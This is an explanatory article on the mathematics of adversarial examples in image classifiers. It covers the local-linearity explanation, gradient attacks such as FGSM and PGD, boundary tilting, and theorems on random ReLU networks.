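# Why adversarial examples exist: the local linearity explanation and its limits

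## Adversarial examples and what a gradient tells you

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the new image a different label. Images are the best-studied case, but Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, point to similar attacks on speech recognition, video processing and malware detection.

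One of the oldest explanations for adversarial examples comes from calculus. A smooth model is nearly linear close to any given input, and when the input has many thousands of coordinates, a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output. This explanation rests on two premises that people often conflate, although a model can satisfy either without the other. The linear approximation has to stay accurate as far out as the attacker's change reaches, and the slope has to be steep compared with the correct answer's initial lead.

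### Scores, margins and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and computes a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If an image of a cat scores 4.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 1.1 for "car", its margin is 0.8. The model errs when the margin falls below zero, so an attacker tries to make it negative. Most attacks do this indirectly by raising the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is high when the correct class scores low relative to the others, so raising it has much the same effect as lowering the margin.

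The attacker may change the image only within a limit, since replacing a cat with a dog would prove nothing. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm defines how the change is measured. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. The two norms can give different orderings of the same changes. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every coordinate by 1/255 is invisible and gives an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of 1.5. Changing one coordinate from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both norms, so the invisible change is the smaller of the two under L∞ but the larger under L2.

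Much of the literature uses the L∞ norm to measure perturbations, partly for a reason given in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

### The 2013 discovery

Attacks on classifiers predate the term "adversarial examples". Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004, when researchers got past linear spam filters by editing the wording of e-mails. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from support vector machines and small neural networks. The attack lowered the classifier's score step by step and pulled the file's features back whenever they moved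 beyond a set distance from the original.

People were startled by how small the change could be for a deep network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that the model assigns x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this optimisation problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. On AlexNet, then a leading image network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel. They published a random selection of the results, in which AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich.

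Random noise has far less effect than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 raised its error rate to 100%, while larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors. The adversarial changes also carried over between models. A set of them, enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, fooled a network trained on an entirely separate set of digit images 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

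They tentatively suggested that the errors sit in low-probability "pockets". Such errors would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that virtually every test case has one nearby. They also described a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that early speculation had blamed "extreme nonlinearity", perhaps combined with too little model averaging and regularisation.

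The comparison with the rationals cannot be literally true, because the scores are continuous functions of the pixels. Wherever the margin is positive, it stays positive within some small distance, so no error can lie inside that distance. The experiments support the weaker claim that almost every image has an error very close to it that random sampling rarely hits. The nonlinearity guess also fits poorly with one result in the same paper. Fooling a purely linear classifier on MNIST, whose errors nonlinearity cannot explain, took an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as for the deeper networks.

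Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change to its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they allow the network to stretch a change by a factor of nearly 800,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. The researchers stress that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist. A steep linear function could produce a large stretch as easily as a highly nonlinear one.

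### A derivative is a statement about a limit

To say how straight a function is near an input, start with the gradient, the list of its slopes along each coordinate. Call the function f, the input x, the step h and the gradient g. The local linear approximation predicts that f(x + h) equals f(x) + g·h, where g·h multiplies each slope by the change in its coordinate and adds the results. The linearity error is the gap between that prediction and the true value. The function is differentiable at x if some g makes the error vanish faster than the step, a condition that *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (2024) writes out for general spaces:

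|f(x + h) − f(x) − g·h| / ‖h‖ → 0 as ‖h‖ → 0.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with x² near 3, where the slope is 6. A step of 0.0001 should therefore raise the value from 9 to 9.0006, and the true value is 9.00060001. The error is 0.00000001, which is one ten-thousandth of the step. If the step were ten times smaller, that fraction would also be ten times smaller.

The condition has to hold for steps in every direction at once, which matters because an attacker chooses the direction. A function can have a slope along every direction and still fail this condition. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the example x₁³/(x₁² + x₂²), with the value 0 at the origin. Its slope there is 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second, so a linear function with those slopes would change by t on a step of (t, t). The function actually changes by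 t/2, however small t is.

Nothing in the definition names a distance. It describes a limit at one input, and it guarantees no particular radius within which the approximation is any good. Consider a margin that depends on a single number t:

f(t) = 1 − t + 50t².

At t = 0 the margin is 1 and its derivative is −1, so under the linear approximation the margin reaches zero at t = 1. The linearity error is 50t². Divided by the step t, the error is 50t, which goes to zero as t approaches zero, so the function is differentiable at t = 0.

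| Step t | Linear prediction | True margin | Error ÷ step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99905 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The margin falls to a minimum of 0.995 at t = 0.01 and returns to its initial value by t = 0.02. There is no adversarial example at any distance, although linear extrapolation from the derivative at 0 would predict one.

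In this example, each premise can hold without the other. With a budget of 1, the slope is steep enough to predict an error, but the linear approximation becomes inaccurate long before t reaches 1. With a budget of 0.001, the approximation is good, but the slope is far too shallow to reduce the margin from 1 to zero. The approximation's failure can also favour the attacker. Replacing +50t² with −50t² leaves the value and derivative at 0 unchanged, so measuring them cannot distinguish the two functions. But the margin now reaches zero at about t = 0.13, much sooner than the linear approximation predicts.

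### Networks made of flat pieces

Unlike a quadratic, many neural networks change slope abruptly, because their units apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This function, defined as max{0, u}, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the most commonly used activation function. A unit is active when its output is positive. ReLU is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so it has no derivative at that point, which is called a kink.

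A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show what follows. Let its output be the margin:

- h₁ = max{0, x₁ − x₂}
- h₂ = max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1}
- margin = 0.5 + h₁ − 2h₂

Once you know which units are active, you can replace each active unit with the expression inside it and each inactive unit with zero. The result is an affine function, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input.

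| Active units | Margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| h₁ only | 0.5 + x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
| h₂ only | 2.5 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ | (−2, −2) |
| both | 2.5 − x₁ − 3x₂ | (−1, −3) |

Each row describes one linear region, a set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function. The same substitution works layer by layer in a deep network, because an affine function of an affine function is affine. The linearity error is zero inside a region, and the functions of neighbouring regions are equal on their shared boundary. The scores of a ReLU network are therefore continuous and piecewise affine, and so is the margin, which has extra kinks where the runner-up class changes. Many classifiers convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which is curved, so the probabilities are not piecewise affine.

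At the input (0.6, 0.2), only h₁ is active, the margin is 0.9 and the gradient is (1, −1). For any L∞ budget up to 0.1, all allowed inputs lie in one linear region, so the linear approximation is exact. With larger budgets, its predictions can fail in two directions. Following the gradient to reduce the margin means lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by equal amounts, and the approximation predicts a margin of zero when each has changed by 0.45. In fact, h₁ switches off when each has changed by 0.2, and the margin stops falling at 0.5. The approximation also predicts that raising both inputs equally has no effect, but the second unit switches on after each has risen by 0.1, and the margin falls below zero once each has risen by more than 0.325.

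The linear approximation is exact inside a region, but, as with differentiability, this doesn't guarantee that it holds over any particular distance, because regions can be very small. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer, whose number of regions is 4 to the power of the number of layers. With ten layers, it divides the unit interval into more than a million pieces. However, its weights were chosen to produce that result, and trained networks may look quite different.

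### From a gradient to an attack

As *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes it, backpropagation returns a function's value and all its partial derivatives at one input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses those derivatives to take a small step, then repeats the process at the new input. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing a full gradient often takes about four to five times the work of evaluating the function once, however many coordinates the input has.

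Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. For an L∞ budget, each step moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss:

new x = clip(current x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at current x)).

The projection step clips any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The attack usually runs several times from random starting points within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step version of the attack, uses the gradient at the original input for the entire distance.

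The two-unit network shows why the starting point matters. In this example, PGD lowers the margin directly, with a budget of 0.35 and steps of 0.15. Starting from (0.6, 0.2), it moves to (0.45, 0.35) and then to (0.30, 0.50), where neither unit is active, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls at a margin of 0.5. Both units are active at (0.75, 0.40), which is also within the budget, and one step from there reaches (0.90, 0.55), where the margin is −0.05 and the model misclassifies the input. A failed run of PGD therefore does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

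The danger seems smaller on the real networks that Mądry and colleagues tested than this toy example suggests. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher losses, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes repeated gradient steps of this kind as the most common and empirically effective way to estimate the worst-case loss.

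The same experiments showed limited signs of the toy network's behaviour. Some successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the loss gradient at the original image, so they would lower the loss under the linear approximation there. As the perturbations grew, their overall correlation with that gradient weakened.

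## The argument from linear models and the first experiments

The first guess, in 2013, was that nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a purely linear model.

### The worst change to a linear score

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score w·x, which multiplies each input coordinate by its own weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive score gives the correct label, so that the score does the job of the margin. An attacker adds a change η, each coordinate of which may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the score moves by w·η. Each coordinate contributes a separate term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The most damaging choice moves every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight:

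η = −ε · sign(w), which changes the score by −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁. No allowed change lowers the score further, so the attack works exactly when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the score.

If the weights have average magnitude m and the image has d pixels, the score drops by εmd. The drop can therefore grow in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit ε on the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", in which the model responds to a faint signal that happens to line up with its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals.

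As an example, let every weight be +1/√d or −1/√d, so the weight vector has length 1 for any d. Let the inputs have size about 1, with signs unrelated to those of the weights. The budget is 0.007, the value that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool GoogLeNet, an image network, on a photograph. It corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales it.

| | d = 784 (MNIST digit) | d = 150,528 (colour photograph) |
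|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the score | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case change | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Typical change from random ±0.007 noise | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The score stays near 1 because its terms mostly cancel. Each term has size 1/√d, and a sum of d terms with unrelated signs grows only as √d. The attacker's terms all have the same sign, so they add up to 0.007 × √d. This rarely changes the label at 784 coordinates but usually can at 150,528. The argument is weakest where it assumes the signs are unrelated, because training chooses the weights to respond to the inputs.

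### Why random noise does so little

The effects of random noise on different pixels partly cancel, as the terms of the score do. In the example above, the deliberate change shifts the score √d times as much as noise of the same size per pixel, which is 28 times as much for the digit and 388 times for the photograph.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial attacks with random changes on real networks. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and used gradients to find a successful attack on each vulnerable image. Then they tried 2,000 random changes per image, at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Euclidean length of the attack. Even at ten times the length, most random changes did not change the label, even though a person could barely make out the object.

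They also proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Suppose two classes each fill a ball of radius 1, with centres 0.1 apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.05 from it. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cause an error with a step only slightly longer than 0.05. For a random step of up to 2.5, fifty times as long, the probability of an error in d dimensions is at most (1 − (0.05/3.5)²)^(d/2), or about 2 in 10 million when d is 150,528.

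That theorem concerns noise of a fixed Euclidean length. Sutton and colleagues warn that noise of a fixed size per pixel behaves differently, because its Euclidean length grows as √d. The bound then levels off instead of shrinking towards zero, just as the effect of noise in the table stays at 0.007.

### From weights to gradients

In a nonlinear model, the gradient at the input takes the place of the weights. Under the local linear approximation, the loss changes by g·η, where g is the gradient of the loss. The same coordinate-by-coordinate argument gives the allowed change that raises this approximation most:

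η = ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped function to get a probability, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. For a deep network, it finds the worst allowed change for a linear approximation, which may not resemble the network at distance ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect neural networks to behave like linear models. Engineers favour ReLU and similar units because nearly linear models are easier to train. Even with sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, they tune the network to keep the units mostly in their near-linear middle range. This makes long linear stretches plausible, but you can't infer their length from it.

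A condition on the gradient makes the requirement precise. Let M be the margin at x, let g now be the gradient of the margin, and move from x in the direction of steepest descent. If the gradient never changed, the margin would fall at the rate ‖g‖ and reach zero at distance M/‖g‖. Suppose instead that the gradient changes along the way, but never by more than a fraction c of its original length. The margin still falls at a rate of at least (1 − c)‖g‖, so it reaches zero no later than

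distance = M / ((1 − c)‖g‖).

With c = ½, the attacker needs at most twice the distance that the linear approximation predicts. The same argument holds for an L∞ budget, with the gradient and its changes measured in the L1 norm.

An adversarial example therefore exists if that distance is within the budget and the gradient changes by much less than its own size along the way. A steep gradient shortens the distance over which the linear approximation has to hold, so a function that is far from linear at large scales can still meet both conditions.

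*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a strict version for ReLU networks, which requires the linear region around x, where the gradient is constant, to extend beyond a distance of M/‖g‖. The theorem also requires the true class to stay the same over that distance, because otherwise the model would be right to change its answer.

The two-unit network from the previous section does not meet the condition because its gradient vanishes before the margin reaches zero. It still has errors in other directions, so the condition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

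### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several models. The shallow softmax classifier in the table computes a linear score for each class. Maxout networks use units that output the largest of several linear functions, so their scores are piecewise linear. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored template.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
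|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These budgets are far larger than 0.007. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, and anyone can see the change. The researchers defended it by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10, they had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

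They also traced the ten class scores of a maxout network along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4. The scores were conspicuously piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over long ranges of ε. Any maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the notable result is that the pieces looked long. However, the test covered only one line through one image.

The RBF result is weaker than it first appears. Goodfellow and colleagues counted the network as resistant because its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on its mistakes, but the attack still produced a wrong label more than half the time. A one-step attack may well also miss errors in such a strongly curved model. RBF units also generalise poorly. When the researchers tried deeper models with enough quadratic behaviour to resist the attack, every one had a high error rate on its training data.

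Two other experiments tested rival explanations. One explanation is that adversarial examples come from the random quirks of individual networks, which averaging should remove, but FGSM still produced a 91.1% error rate against an ensemble of twelve maxout networks. The other is that networks lack experience of altered images, in which case training with noise should help. A network trained with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise up to that size misclassified 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. The cancellation argument predicts that noise will help little, because random changes almost never line up with the gradient.

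### Why different models make the same mistakes

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial changes carry over from one network to another. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by supposing that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Their weights would then point in similar directions, and a change aligned with one model's gradient would be roughly aligned with the other models' gradients.

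To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and showed them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time when both were wrong. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

The difference supports the idea that part of the deep network's behaviour is linear. But the RBF network, which supposedly works differently, still agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time and with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. The agreement may instead arise because some digits look alike, so that most models would mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 more readily than for a 0. Only the gap of 30 percentage points clearly relates to linearity, and it comes from three models and one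 dataset.

The linear account also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because any large enough change with a positive dot product with the loss gradient should work. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and it usually stayed small in random directions between these as well. In a normally trained network, the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

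That result is strong evidence against isolated pockets, but an exactly linear model could not produce it. With ten classes, a linear classifier has at most nine flat boundaries around each class, so an exact search would find at most nine useful directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Paiton and colleagues used an approximate search, which may account for some of the directions beyond nine, but so many close directions suggest that the boundary is curved.

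### What a successful single step proves

When FGSM succeeds, it shows that an adversarial example exists and that the gradient at x was still a useful guide at distance ε. It does not show that the linearity error was small. For example, with the margin 1 − t − 50t² from the previous section, a single step of 0.2 succeeds even though the linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.8. Testing linearity requires comparing the predicted change in the margin with the actual change, but an error rate measures only how often the margin fell below zero.

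*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) nevertheless uses the loss of accuracy under FGSM as a proxy for how linear a network is. This confuses the two premises, because a network can lose more accuracy when its gradient becomes steeper relative to its margin, even if its linearity doesn't change. It is also possible for a perfectly linear classifier to lose no accuracy, if its margin is large enough.

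The advantage of iterative attacks such as PGD over FGSM doesn't show that the linear explanation is wrong either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the linear theory struggles to explain this advantage. The two attacks would do equally well if the margin were exactly linear, so the gap proves there is some nonlinearity. But the sufficient condition allows the gradient to change by as much as half its size, and recomputing the gradient would help the attacker even then. On the MNIST maxout network, FGSM's single step already caused an 89.4% error rate, so a longer attack with the same budget could add at most 10.6 percentage points.

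### Does the score grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the scaling argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the attacker's change w·η grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x, so the ratio between them stays constant.

The earlier example is consistent with both views. With weights of ±1/√d and inputs of size about 1, the score is √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the weight vector. The worst-case change is ε√d. The factor √d cancels, so the attack succeeds when ε is greater than cos θ. Extra pixels therefore help the attacker only if they make cos θ smaller. When the signs of the weights are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, cos θ is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for the digit and 0.0026 for the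 photograph. When the weights match a pattern that fills a fixed share of the image, cos θ doesn't shrink as d grows.

Tanay and Griffin tested the objection by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a wide gap between the classes, at each size, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling the SVM on 99% of test digits required changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, these changes are nearly the same size, 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

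Interpolation adds pixels but almost no information, so here one would expect cos θ to stay fixed. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved something similar for all possible classifiers. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a square block of copies does not change the unavoidable level of vulnerability per pixel. Yet networks trained in the usual way on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those trained on the originals. Networks trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted scaling, so Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the training process.

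Photographs do contain more detail at higher resolution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. If the score stayed fixed, as in the simple example, the required change would fall by a factor of 39. If the score grew as fast as the attack's effect on it, the required change would stay the same.

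For the most robust model at each size, it fell about 6-fold on photographs of food and more than 20-fold on the task of identifying which AI generator had made an image. Among undefended networks, the drop on these two tasks ranged from about 6.5-fold to about 130-fold. So vulnerability does seem to grow with dimension in trained networks, although Tanay and Griffin are right that the formal argument doesn't establish this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growth comes from the data or from the architecture, for example from gradients that grow with the number of inputs.

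### A linear classifier that small changes cannot fool

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which linearity does not make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change every pixel on the right by about 0.5, which turns that half grey. Doubling that change produces a genuine image of the other class.

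This classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, but its margin is large compared with ε‖w‖₁ for any small ε. It is a counterexample to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Their weaker claim, that a linear model can have adversarial examples, still holds. The sufficient condition gives the correct result here, because the predicted distance to the boundary is much larger than a small perturbation budget, and an image changed enough to cross the boundary no longer belongs to its original class.

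A related objection is that the perturbations that fool linear models look different from those that fool deep networks. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of logistic regression on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, but Tanay and Griffin point out that the changes are easy to see and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool GoogLeNet are imperceptible and look like noise, so the weakness of linear models may be a different and milder phenomenon. But part of this contrast probably comes from the datasets, since on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues needed changes of almost the same size to fool a linear classifier as to fool deeper networks.

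### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation, called boundary tilting. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values and hardly vary in some directions. A classifier's boundary can tilt in such a direction with almost no loss of accuracy, because there are hardly any images there to misclassify. As it tilts, it comes closer to the images on both sides.

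The effect appears even in two dimensions. Suppose the averages of two classes lie at +1 and −1 on one axis, and the data do not vary along the second. A boundary perpendicular to the first axis is at distance 1 from each average. Tilting it by an angle θ reduces the distance to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81° and 0.017 at 89°, without changing any image's label. If the data vary slightly along the second axis, tilting changes a few labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the variance there is a millionth of the variance along the first, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of labels.

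They then showed that training can produce such a tilt. They trained linear SVMs on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class averages grew from about 4° at the strongest level to about 83° at the weakest, where the adversarial changes were small and noise-like, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. They also replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained without regularisation. The previously immune classifier tilted by about 87° to fit the noise.

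These results led them to blame overfitting for the strongest adversarial examples. One of their own experiments complicates that, because it produced a strongly tilted classifier that performed well on new data. When they normalised each pixel before training and tuned the regularisation for accuracy, test error improved slightly to 1.2%, even though the tilt was about 86°.

Boundary tilting is more compatible with the linear argument than it first appears. In a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so the boundary lies close to the data exactly when the gradient is large compared with the margin. One possible reason, according to the tilting explanation, is that training can put large weights on directions in which the data barely vary. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018)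 makes the same connection and adds that such directions are common when there are many inputs. They can also occur with very few inputs. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) uses a two-dimensional image space to argue that the closeness of the boundary matters in any dimension.

The tilting explanation was a conjecture for deep networks, because Tanay and Griffin ran their experiments on linear classifiers and inferred a nonlinear equivalent mainly from how similar the perturbations looked. Even if they are right, tilting explains only why the boundary is close to the data. It doesn't explain how far the linear approximation holds, since a nearby boundary can be flat or sharply curved.

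## Theorems about random and trained networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved both premises of the linear explanation. They have proved much less about trained networks.

A random network is an untrained network whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. It has one output, f(x), and the sign of f(x) is the label. These labels mean nothing, so an adversarial example here is just an input whose label was flipped by a change much smaller than the original input. The absolute value of f(x) serves as the margin. The theorems use the L2 norm to measure changes, so the attacker steps along the gradient, whereas FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

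This line of proofs begins with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* by Daniely and Shacham (2020). They proved that for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each far narrower than the one before, an attacker who follows the gradient in many small steps will almost always flip the sign of the output. They conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) confirmed the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and proved that one gradient step is enough.

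### The calculation for one hidden layer

Bubeck and colleagues studied the function

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k.

Here k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. Each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each w is a vector of d random weights, scaled to have length about 1. The input has length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size.

In a network of ReLU units, each w·x is normally distributed with a typical size of about 1. ReLU sets half of these values to zero, so the average square of a term in the output sum is ½. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so a sum of k of them grows only as √k. Dividing by √k gives an output of typical size √½, or 0.71, at any width.

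The gradient is the sum of a·w over the active units, again divided by √k. About half the units are active, and each contributes a vector of length 1 with a random sign. The same cancellation gives a gradient of length about 0.71.

If the gradient never changed, the output would reach zero after a step of about 0.71/0.71 = 1. The input has length √d, so the relative change is of order 1/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, that is about 0.26%.

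This ratio is the cos θ of the previous section. The output of a ReLU network without bias terms equals the dot product of its gradient and its input, so dividing the output by the lengths of both gives the cosine of the angle between them. Tanay and Griffin objected that this cosine need not shrink as images grow. In a random network it does shrink, because the weights are independent of the input, so randomness alone makes the gradient large compared with the output. Most of each proof is spent establishing the other premise, that the gradient barely changes between the input and the boundary, which the sufficient condition in the previous section requires.

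For smooth activation functions, Bubeck and colleagues bounded the network's second derivatives. Their bound implies that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the gradient changes by at most about 1/√d per unit of distance in any direction. This change is negligible over the distance of about 1 that the attacker needs, and it stays small over any distance much shorter than √d.

### Why kinks do little damage

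A ReLU network's gradient changes only in jumps, when a unit switches on or off, so the network has no useful second derivatives to bound. The proof has to show that the total change from these jumps is small, even though they are frequent.

A step of length 1 changes a unit's input w·x by about 1/√d. The input is itself about 1 in size, so the unit switches only if its input was already very close to zero. For a step at right angles to x, the probability of switching is the angle between the old and new x divided by π, or about 0.0008 when d is 150,528. In a layer of 100,000 units, about 80 would switch.

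Each switch adds or removes one vector of length 1/√k, which is 0.003 in this layer. The vectors have random signs, so 80 of them combine to a length of about √80 × 0.003, or 0.03. That is 4% of the gradient's length. In a wider layer more units switch, but each changes the gradient less, and the total stays at 4%.

This estimate assumes that the attacker chose the direction without looking at the weights. A real attacker uses the weights and might find a direction in which unusually many units switch or their jumps line up. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bounded the change in the gradient for every step in the ball at once. They laid a fine grid over the ball and showed that the bound is so unlikely to fail at any one grid point that it probably holds at all of them.

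Kinks cause difficulty between grid points, because two inputs can be extremely close and still have different gradients. For wide layers, the researchers proved that at most 4d units switch between an input and its nearest grid point, which is few compared with k. For narrower layers, they counted the units whose input is close to zero at x and showed that few others can switch. The result holds for widths up to roughly exp(d^0.24).

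Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. They wrote the difference between the gradients at two inputs as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the units that switch in that layer, multiplied by the weights above and below. Their bound on each term depends on the narrowest layer before it. A signal that has passed through a narrow layer can vary in only a few directions, so a much smaller grid of points covers every change an attacker can make to it. As the network grows, the total change in the gradient shrinks towards zero, while the gradient's length stays above a constant that depends only on depth.

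These theorems concern very large networks, and their constants are impractically large. For narrower layers, Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient by 60/log d. With natural logarithms, this bound is 5 for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, which is seven times the length of the gradient. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the smallest layer, counting the input as a layer, to be larger than a power of the logarithm of the largest layer. With one hidden layer, that power is 240. For the same photograph, the logarithm of the input size is 11.9, and 11.9 to the power of 240 has 259 digits, so no image is large enough to meet the requirement.

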